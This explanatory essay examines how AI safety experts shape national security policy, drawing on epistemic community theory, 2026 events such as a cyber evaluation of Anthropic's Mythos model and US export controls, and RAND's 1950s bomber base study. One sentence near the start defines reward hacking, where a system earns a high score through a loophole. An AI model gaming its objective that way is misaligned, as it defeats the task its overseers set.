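# How AI Safety Experts Influence National Security Strategy, and the Risks

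## Who are the AI safety experts, and what counts as shaping national security strategy?

Governments depend on technical specialists to tell them what artificial intelligence (AI) can do when they decide how to arm themselves with it, regulate it and compete over it. On 15 April 2026, for instance, two British ministers warned the country's business leaders that Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, was substantially more capable at cyber attack than any model the government had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They based this judgement on tests by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's team for evaluating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

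The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. The ministers left that caveat out. The omission probably did little harm, because their advice (keep software up to date, discuss cyber risk at the board) was sound either way. It would have mattered far more if they had been deciding whether to ban the model.

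### The AI safety community

Many of the people who advise governments on such questions belong to the AI safety community, which is made up of researchers, laboratory staff, evaluators, think tanks and funders who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Its ideas came more from philosophy than from engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people could destroy humanity without malice, by pursuing a badly chosen goal. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), these worries turned into a technical programme with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five research problems. They included reward hacking, where a system earns a high score through a loophole instead of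 doing the task, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising work that people cannot fully check. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good and ranks preventing AI catastrophe near the top. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the movement's best-known AI funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), put more than $205 million into the field between January 2024 and roughly the end of 2025. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, an AI news outlet.

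Nobody keeps a register of AI safety experts, and any count would depend on who qualifies as one. The field is small compared with the AI industry, but it is growing fast. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Some experts work at the companies that build frontier AI, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models from outside the companies, or at universities, where Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley has been a base since 2016. Policy institutes such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explain the research to officials.

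People move easily between these employers. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at CAISI, the US government office that tests frontier AI. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has changed its name twice. Since 2026 its full name, according to NIST, has been the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. These ties don't prove that anyone's judgement is biased. People who know each other share information faster, and few outsiders know the models well enough to test them. But a government looking for advisers with no friends, former colleagues or funders in common with the companies will have few to choose from.

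The community also tends to define its subject narrowly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that members often describe safety as preventing catastrophe from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The paper's own definition includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. The choice of definition matters because it helps determine whom officials treat as experts and consult.

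Governments also need experts from outside the AI safety community. In November 2026, Anthropic shared new results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes that should withstand quantum computers, with a group of cryptographers. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack fell far short of breaking current US standards and advised everyone to keep adopting those standards. Making that judgment required knowledge of cryptography but no particular view about the future of AI.

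A company's safety researchers can want different things from the executives and lobbyists who speak for it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers before publication for unflattering implications, and that this shaped which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar for claims about how good AI would become was "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides. Officials who hear only from the company's representatives therefore learn about the research after it has been screened in this way. Researchers have sometimes opposed their own managers in public, which is why *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats them both as an epistemic community (a network of recognised experts who share values and a policy aim) and as organised workers.

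Warnings of danger do not reliably separate the two groups either. Executives also warn of catastrophe, and some then argue that their own firm must build the technology before a less careful one does. Transformer calls this safety-washing. Some researchers sincerely hold the same view, so officials may struggle to tell whether they are hearing a warning, a sales pitch, or occasionally both.

### How the community forms and spreads its beliefs

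Shazeda Ahmed, a specialist in AI ethics and in technology in China, studied the AI safety community from outside with four colleagues at Princeton. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examines how the community develops and sustains itself. Ahmed said in a podcast interview (transcript on Podchaser) that they began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business collapsed that year. In a companion study, they looked at what people who work on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) do all day.

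The 2024 paper examines four sites where the community makes and passes on its beliefs:

- Web forums and career advice, through which students find the ideas and then jobs that act on them
- Forecasting, where members put dates and probabilities on advanced AI
- Safety research, much of which appears online without peer review
- Prize competitions, which pay for work on questions the community has chosen

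Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A typical recruit has studied computer science, mathematics or physics, reads a small canon of books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and joins forums where people quickly build on each other's posts because they think the matter is urgent. Members then take jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a steady voice in public debate. On this account, members present moral convictions and factual claims together, and an outsider has to separate the two before judging either.

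The study describes a culture and cannot show how many members hold a given view. Because it started from one funder with close ties to effective altruism, it probably made effective altruism look like a larger part of that culture than a sample of company safety teams would have. A belief that spreads through a close-knit community can still be correct. For example, the validity of UK AISI's result on the simulated network depends on the test, regardless of what the testers have read.

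Members have mostly answered such criticism by conceding that they are insular and defending how quickly they publish. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time given how fast frontier AI moves. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has been more critical of his own community. In 2023 he listed the reasons colleagues gave him for avoiding the usual academic venues, including that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

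In a more formal response, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for documenting and checking safety claims. Its pilot check of ten alignment papers found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations seriously. This evidence is thin, since a single coder checked only ten papers, but a larger sample is under way. For a government, this may still be the most useful of these criticisms, because it has an obvious remedy in paying someone else to repeat the test.

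### What it means to shape strategy

A national security strategy sets out the threats a government sees, its goals and the means it will use. American presidents send Congress a document with that title, but the term also covers choices about budgets, weapons, alliances and export rules that no single document contains. Doctrine is the narrower set of settled ideas a state uses to decide what its forces and technologies are for and how to use them. One question of doctrine is whether frontier AI is a weapon to keep from rivals or a product to sell to them.

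Declaratory policy is what a government says it would do, which may differ from its operational plans. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made declaratory policy about AI in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders have little means of checking whether either government then changed its launch procedures.

Claims that experts "shaped" a strategy often run together four kinds of influence that need different evidence.

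**Putting an issue on the agenda** means getting officials to treat it as their problem. For example, the US State Department commissioned a report on AI risk whose authors spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to the hosts of Ahmed's interview on Podchaser. This sort of influence is fairly easy to document. It is also easy for a government to grant, since commissioning a report commits nobody to following it.

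**Supplying the concepts** is a deeper form of influence, because officials who adopt a term tend to adopt some of the reasoning behind it. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, describes "safety" as a boundary object, a term loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate under it. Wang argues that American export controls on advanced chips were mostly about competition with China, but that talk of an AI cold war made them look like a safety measure too. Wang adds that rising tension with China may increase catastrophic risk as much as reduce it. Officials can use a concept that experts have spread for purposes the experts never intended.

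**Changing a decision** is the hardest kind of influence to prove, because it requires showing that officials would have chosen differently without the advice. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them 18 days later. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and business leaders asked in the meantime for the controls to be removed. Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that during the same period the company built a new safeguard and CAISI tested it. We can't tell from the order of events which of these affected the decision to lift the controls.

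**Changing what agencies do afterwards** means influencing their staff, budgets and routines once a decision has left the news. NIST says CAISI's duties include evaluating AI capabilities relevant to cyber attack, biosecurity and chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by then its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. It would therefore have been premature for an expert to treat the founding of such an office as a lasting success.

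### Why the early nuclear era is the usual comparison

Writers on AI and security often draw a parallel with the 1950s and 1960s, when civilian strategists worked out how the United States should deploy, use or limit its nuclear weapons. They typically worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that grew out of a project for the US Army Air Forces at the end of the Second World War and still advises on defence. No general had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so command experience counted for less than usual, and officials had reason to listen to people who could think carefully about hypothetical cases. Officials who worry about frontier AI are in a similar position, because nobody has seen the worst dangers and advisers argue about them from tests, models and scenarios.

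It is less clear whether today's experts could have a comparable effect. *Activism by the AI Community* reports doubts that specialists on military AI are a coherent enough group to match the influence of the experts who once argued for limiting ballistic missile defences.

The American government owned its nuclear weapons and the related secrets, and RAND's analysts needed its permission to see them. Private firms build frontier AI, so the government depends on them to evaluate it. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and Anthropic has promised to supply much of what the government needs to test its models: early access, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power.

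Unlike a warhead, AI is also used by civilians every day. When the export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Civilians are also partly responsible for defence. Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses because the government could not protect them alone, and mainly asked company boards to look after their own software and passwords. AI experts have to think about this audience, which RAND's strategists rarely had to do, and a mistaken warning from AI experts can disrupt ordinary businesses within hours.

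## When do governments adopt the ideas of experts?

By the early 1990s, scholars who had looked for scientists' influence on American policy had mostly found it slight and short-lived. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) acknowledged this in his introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* and tried to explain the exceptions, such as the atmospheric scientists who helped persuade governments to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He called such groups epistemic communities, and his theory is still the usual starting point for asking when expert advice changes policy.

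### Haas's theory

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Members can come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common, which the ozone scientists illustrate:

- Principled beliefs, which give members a reason to act (the ozone layer is worth protecting, even at some cost to industry)
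- Causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would therefore help (chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, break ozone down)
- Notions of validity, meaning the group's own criteria for weighing evidence (measurements and models of the atmosphere)
- A common policy enterprise, meaning practical work on a set of problems in the belief that it will improve human welfare (phasing the chemicals out)

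A group needs all four to qualify as an epistemic community. Economists share methods and a good deal of causal theory but not political values, so Haas would count only a subgroup such as the Keynesians. Members of an interest group want the same thing but may not agree on how the world works. Haas expects an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate when the evidence turns against it, and an interest group to keep lobbying. Probably few groups meet such a high standard for long.

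Experts gain influence through uncertainty, then interpretation, then institutionalisation. Haas uses "uncertainty" to mean that officials don't understand a physical or social process and need someone to explain what will happen if they intervene. This is different from uncertainty about a rival's intentions, and raw data won't remove it. Officials don't always notice that they lack this understanding, and they often ask for help only when there is a crisis. A crisis also weakens resistance to new ideas, because leaders can't tell which policies will keep them in power and agencies find that their standard procedures no longer work.

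The experts then explain what causes the problem, how it connects to other issues and which responses would fail. Ruling out options can matter as much as recommending one, since officials tend to settle for the first acceptable choice.

Experts' influence lasts longer when members of their community take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, where their assumptions become routine. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, conclude that experts' influence persists mainly through the institutions they help to create.

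Haas's boldest claim is that experts can change what a state believes its interests are. He argues that a government can't work out its interest in a problem it doesn't understand, whereas many theories of international relations take interests as given and explain only how states pursue them. Experts can tell officials what is at stake for them, or explain the problem and let officials draw the conclusion. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) retells a case from the special issue. Governments at first did not discuss services as a form of trade, and they thought that opening services to foreign competition was risky. A network of specialists convinced them that they would benefit, and services became part of the world trade talks.

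Haas accepts that although experts may influence the form a policy takes, how far states follow the experts' preferences still depends strongly on the distribution of power between states. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, studied the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights.

National security decisions usually involve those fights. Ronald Krebs, a critic whom Cross quotes, accepts that expert communities may dominate technical questions, including details of how to use military force, but doubts that leaders rely on them for the basic questions of international relations. If he is right, AI experts might decide how a government tests a model but have little say in whether that government treats China as a rival.

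The theory is also about experts' influence, not whether they are right. A community's consensus is only what its members currently accept, so a government can adopt it faithfully and still get the policy wrong.

### Cohesion and professionalism

Most research after 1992 classified a group as either an epistemic community or not. Cross treats this as a matter of degree and proposes that more cohesive groups will have more influence on policy. Outsiders give extra weight to recognised experts who present a shared view, and a group with strong internal ties can overcome disagreements that would split a less cohesive one.

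Cross judges a group's cohesion by its professionalism, which has four measures: how competitively the group selects and trains members, how often they meet and how good the meetings are, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. A group can be weak on one measure and strong overall. The common culture can even matter more to members than orders from home. When senior military officials in the European Union receive instructions from their capitals that would break an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

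Cross also doubts that experts depend on crises as much as Haas thought. Uncertainty is normal in international affairs, so experts are always at work, and a group may need to have gained officials' attention before a crisis comes. Experts can also work inside government, where they can easily reach decision-makers. Cross collects other scholars' findings that experts have more influence when they arrive while officials are still defining the problem, when they have respected quantitative data, and when their proposals fit what an institution already does. People who warn about AI systems that don't exist yet have far less quantitative data than AI evaluators, who get it from their tests.

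Cross hypothesizes that more cohesive expert groups have more influence, and leaves this for others to test. Cohesion has drawbacks as well as benefits for the officials who receive a group's advice, because shared training and frequent meetings help its members agree whether or not they are right.

### Rival explanations

Critics of Haas accept that officials consult experts. They doubt that the consultation changes very much.

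Officials may pick experts to justify a decision they have already made. Haas concedes that this happens, and adds that officials can share the blame with the experts if the policy fails. The historian Bruce Kuklick reached a similar conclusion about many civilian strategists of the nuclear era. Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2011) calls such groups "governmental" because decision-makers select the members. The Delors Committee, for example, supplied the technical means for a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted.

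Dunlop distinguishes between influence over means and influence over ends. A committee can have no say over the goal but a great deal of say over how to reach it. The relationship between officials and experts can also change. In Dunlop's study of livestock growth hormones, European Commission officials first used their experts for political advantage and later came to share some of their outlook. Haas likewise thinks that experts whom officials consult for political reasons sometimes move policy towards goals nobody in government had planned.

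Another explanation is that coalitions of interests win policy fights, and experts are one part of those coalitions. James Sebenius, a negotiation specialist who contributed to the 1992 issue, argued that an epistemic community starts as a "natural coalition" of believers and has to bargain with other groups to become a "winning coalition". Paul Sabatier's work on advocacy coalitions similarly groups researchers with the officials, lobbyists and campaigners who share their aims. On either account, it may be a mistake to ask what the experts achieved by themselves. Wang's account of American chip controls fits this view, since the language of safety accompanied a policy aimed mostly at China.

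John Kingdon emphasized timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described problems, proposals and politics as three mostly separate streams. Specialists keep proposals ready for years. When a crisis or a change of government opens a short "policy window", someone with enough standing presents one of those proposals as a solution to a current problem. Experts can therefore succeed with an argument that failed a year earlier. Haas also thinks crises matter, but in his account officials learn from the experts, whereas Kingdon's politicians may already want to act and be looking for a proposal.

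### Four tests of influence

All these explanations can be partly true of the same decision. The following questions help to tell them apart.

| Question | What would count in favour of expert influence | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the idea come first? | Experts proposed it before officials committed themselves | Officials chose experts to justify a decision |
| Did officials take up its specific content? | The policy contains the experts' definitions, thresholds or methods | Officials borrowed only the vocabulary or prestige |
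| Did officials act against their prior interests? | They accepted a cost that they had earlier refused | An existing coalition got what it already wanted |
| Would they have acted anyway? | Comparable governments without the advice chose differently | A crisis or a change of government was enough |

The questions follow the method of Haas, who recommends identifying a community's members and their beliefs, tracing their contacts with officials over time, and looking for credible alternatives that their advice closed off. He also recommends comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing the periods before and after it became active.

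The order in which an expert's report and a policy appeared is the easiest evidence to establish, but it can mislead, because officials may have told the expert in private what they wanted before the report came out. Specific content is better evidence of influence, because the same technical definition or numerical threshold rarely appears in both a report and a policy by coincidence. But such a match mostly shows influence over how a government pursues its goals. A ministry could copy an expert's testing method word for word to serve a goal the expert opposes.

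Evidence about prior interests is harder to interpret. A government may accept a policy's drawbacks because experts changed its mind, because the drawbacks shrank, or because an election brought in people who never objected to them. Haas's cases include a clearer example from industry, in which atmospheric scientists working for a company stood by their findings on ozone even though these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs.

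Whether a government would have chosen the same policy without its experts is the most important question and the hardest to answer. Few countries have frontier AI companies or nuclear weapons, so there are few comparisons to make. Even a good comparison can leave cause and effect unclear. Dunlop found that expert communities in Europe and the United States read the same evidence on livestock hormones differently, and that each side used its own experts to justify its policy. The experts' disagreement might have caused the difference in policy, or each government might have listened to the experts it preferred.

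Access alone passes none of these tests. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Showing that he had influence would require finding a senator who later acted differently because of his testimony. But failing the tests doesn't prove that experts had no effect. Dunlop argues that researchers should look first at what officials learned, because experts usually do their work early and affect the final policy only indirectly.

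### Is the AI safety community one epistemic community?

Dunlop counted 638 works that cite Haas's essay on epistemic communities and found that few identify a community by the four elements Haas says its members share. Most apply the term to any group of experts who give policy advice. The AI safety community looks less unified under Haas's stricter definition.

Its members do share the broad value that preventing severe harm from advanced AI is very important. They disagree about what this permits, above all about whether a company that fears the technology should build it. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, led the effort,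 and its newsletter counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the signers as a "rare coalition", which seems right. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, both of whom have warned for years that AI could destroy humanity. Another signer is Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and whom *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) links with e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance faster. The signers could agree about one company without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, or why. Because people chose whether to sign, the number of signers doesn't show how many safety researchers share their view, and many safety researchers work at Anthropic.

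The experts disagree more deeply in their causal beliefs. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a poll from that spring of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Its results look very different, but the two organisations asked about different milestones.

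| Forecasters (2026) | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Expert panel, April and May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, assuming it happens this century |
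| Superforecasters, April and May | The same occupational milestone | Median of 2047, on the same assumption |
| Expert panel, April and May | AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | Even odds by 2030 |
| Superforecasters, April and May | The same software milestone | Even odds by 2028 |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different milestones, and AI could automate AI research well before it could do every office job, so the 23-year gap overstates the disagreement. But the disagreement is still large. The AI Futures Project gives close to even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and that milestone is about as demanding as the panel's occupational one.

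Some of that gap may come from when the forecasts were made, because forecasters have been changing their minds quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is another separate milestone, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The expert panel might also give earlier dates if someone polled it today. In an earlier round, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This is a reason to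 suspect that the panel was too cautious, although one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

The panel's members also disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half the variation in its forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. When an official hears that "experts expect" some date, that date is the middle of a very wide range of forecasts.

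Experts also disagree about what would follow from rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They contrast this position with technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, and attribute that belief to many AI chief executives. Two of them had laid the groundwork in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

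Haas suggests deciding who belongs to a community by checking whether their models share the same key variables. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on how much AI accelerates AI research. For Kapoor and colleagues, the main variable is how fast institutions can adapt. By Haas's test, the two groups are separate communities, even though both take AI very seriously.

The AI safety field has only partly established shared standards of evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. They collected the ethics papers from two conferences but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, so they gathered many of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Still, the field has some common measures. METR's "time horizon" measures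 the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how many hours they would take a human expert, which gives people who disagree about the 2040s at least one shared figure to debate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict that figure, and the AI Futures Project built its original model on it, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The policy aims only partly overlap. The AI Futures Project has published proposals for pacing frontier AI through American regulation. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience, with alignment as one part. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers mostly anticipate risks from AI's capabilities while ethics researchers mostly study injustice and present harms, but that both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They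 compared only titles and abstracts, so their study identifies shared topics more reliably than shared positions.

AI safety experts also score unevenly on Cross's measures. They have a strong common culture, as Ahmed and colleagues found, and their training programmes have become competitive. Their shared professional norms are weaker, and Navaie was still proposing a basic code for checking safety claims in 2026.

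The AI safety community is therefore best described as a coalition that contains several smaller epistemic communities. Evaluators at METR, UK AISI and CAISI probably come closest to Haas's definition. They study a fairly narrow question, what a given model can do. They broadly agree on what counts as evidence, and that someone outside the company should run the tests. Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development soon may be another epistemic community. Kapoor and colleagues belong to a rival one, largely outside the coalition. The signers of November 2026 were a coalition in Sebenius's sense, even broader than the AI safety community.

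A coalition can be politically stronger than a small group of like-minded specialists, but it can't offer officials the authority of a consensus. Haas noted that when experts split into factions, the outcome tends to depend more on politics than on technical merit. Few experts dispute an evaluator's account of what a model did in a test, but many dispute a forecaster's advice to slow down or speed up AI development, so a minister who dislikes that advice can easily find an expert who disagrees with it.

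## How far did civilian strategists shape American nuclear policy?

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the only nuclear attacks in history were the two US attacks on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. In Fred Kaplan's history of the strategists, *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the young economist Alain Enthoven tells a senior officer, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have," to cut short an argument.

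### Why the Air Force paid civilians to think

Project RAND began in 1946 as a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit, the RAND Corporation, two years later. General Henry Arnold and the other founders wanted civilian scientists to keep helping the air forces as they had during the war. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a collection of anniversary essays by its own staff, describes how the analysts had access to Air Force officials, plans and intelligence, and chose many of their own subjects. Their first report, in 1946, assessed whether a satellite could orbit the Earth and what use it would be.

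Few of the civilian strategists had studied strategy. James Digby, who worked at RAND for 40 years, recalls that one colleague had the library order Sun Tzu's works and another organised games of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces.

Four of the strategists became well known. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, argued in 1946 that the main purpose of American forces must now be to prevent wars rather than win them. Albert Wohlstetter, who trained in mathematical logic, studied which forces would survive an attack. Herman Kahn, a physicist, asked how many people would survive a nuclear war and how quickly the economy would recover. Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent about a year at RAND from 1958, studied how opponents bargain through threats.

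The Air Force was free to ignore civilian strategists, and it could also keep their work from others. In the late 1950s, when the Air Force was thinking only about intercontinental war, a RAND team studied a hypothetical limited nuclear war in Iran. The Air Staff delayed the release of the results.

### The bomber base study

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. Most of its bombers would soon be B-47s, which could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. Soviet industrial targets were at least 3,300 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the B-47s at home in peacetime and move them overseas when war broke out. They would wait there for several days before their first strike and return there between strikes.

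According to RAND's essays, Air Force planners assumed that they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first. In that case, the best base is usually the one that lets bombers hit the most targets. Wohlstetter's team asked what would happen if Soviet bombs reached the bases first. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), known as R-266, compared four ways of basing the same bombers by the cost of destroying the same Soviet targets while under attack.

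| Basing system | How it would work | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Bombers operate from bases close to the Soviet Union | Moderate cost if the Soviet Union used 30 bombs against the bases, but about as costly as air refuelling if it used 120 |
| Intermediate overseas bases | The same, from bases further back | The worst of the four: expensive to reach targets from, and still vulnerable |
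| US bases with air refuelling | Bombers fly from home and tankers refuel them in flight | Safer on the ground, but a campaign would cost about 3.2 times as much as with ground refuelling |
| US bases with ground refuelling | Bombers fly from home and land overseas only to refuel | The cheapest, and the least sensitive to the size of the Soviet attack |

Refuelling in the air cost more than refuelling on the ground mostly because of the tankers. Longer flights needed more tankers, and each added tanker extended the range by less than the one before. Compared with a B-47 flying 1,750 nautical miles without refuelling, a B-47 with tankers cost three times as much at 3,600 miles, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200. A refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s.

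The overseas operating bases were cheap to attack from but hard to protect. Five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, so crews would have little warning of an attack. Bases in the United States were safer only if the alarm came in time. The team estimated that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, could lose 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers if one mass attack in 1956 aimed 120 bombs at it. With adequate warning, most could take off before the bombs fell, and SAC would lose under 20 per cent.

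This led the team to its most important principle, which was that bombers are safest when they are away from the base under attack. If the Air Force spread its bombers over twice as many bases, the Soviet Union could build twice as many bombs, and it could build bigger ones if the bombers were parked further apart on each base. But a bomber that stopped at a forward base for two or three hours, at times an enemy couldn't predict, would probably be gone when the bombs arrived, however many there were. Since the team had "no reliable knowledge" of what Soviet forces would be like in 1956, it preferred a system that would still work if its estimates were wrong.

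Some of the recommendations were risky. The team wanted unidentified aircraft on American radar to trigger SAC's evacuation automatically, and suggested a threshold low enough to send the bombers up two or three times a year. The 1996 essays credit the study with moving American deterrence from a first-strike to a second-strike posture, but R-266's summary is mainly about the cost of a bombing campaign. The team tested its options mostly against Soviet industrial targets and did not ask whether the United States should plan to destroy them.

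### What the Air Force did with it

The Air Force heard the results well before R-266 came out in April 1954. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the sequel to the base study, says that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND in 1952 to speed up the work. The team finished in 1953, wrote a short summary and briefed it throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. An Air Staff committee wrote its own analysis of the study that September.

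By early 1954 the Air Force was planning to fly some B-47 wings from the United States and use overseas bases only as stops on the way, much as the team had advised. The team's briefings came before these changes and may have influenced them, but R-266 itself attributes the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons. It also notes that the Air Force already planned to use its heavy bombers in roughly this way and had an evacuation plan.

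Later decisions followed the team's advice less closely. Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, RAND's own history of its air base research, lists the protections the Air Force eventually chose: early warning, interceptor aircraft, keeping some bombers ready for take-off, and dispersal. The team had pressed hard for warning and quick evacuation but was unenthusiastic about splitting up bomber wings, which it thought usually cost more than it saved once evacuation worked. By the end of the decade, new jet tankers had made air refuelling the normal way for American heavy bombers to reach the Soviet Union, although R-266 had rejected it as too expensive for the 1950s.

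In 1956 RAND warned that a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent a sizeable American counter-attack. It found that the Air Force had plans for most kinds of protection, "but not enough in any of them", and recommended about fifty further measures. Together, the measures would cost about 5 per cent of what the government already planned to spend on Strategic Air Command and its defence, and less than $60 million of that was urgent.

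The changing threat was part of the difficulty. Two months before R-266 appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences they recommended for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles. The 1956 report proposed blast-resistant shelters. According to RAND's essays, the Air Force resisted hardening its forces until about 1960, when Henry Rowen, another member of the base study team, argued for moving the new Atlas missile from an above-ground launcher into an underground silo.

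The base study probably sped up a change that Soviet bombs would eventually have forced the Air Force to make. Its clearest effect was that planners had to address how the bombers would survive an attack, even when they preferred solutions other than the study's.

### Surviving an attack and owning many weapons

Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which the journal *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. He wrote that deterrence depends on the weapons a country would have left after an attack, and that even a large force could be left with very few. He was responding to the many politicians and commentators who believed that neither side would dare to attack once both had hydrogen bombs.

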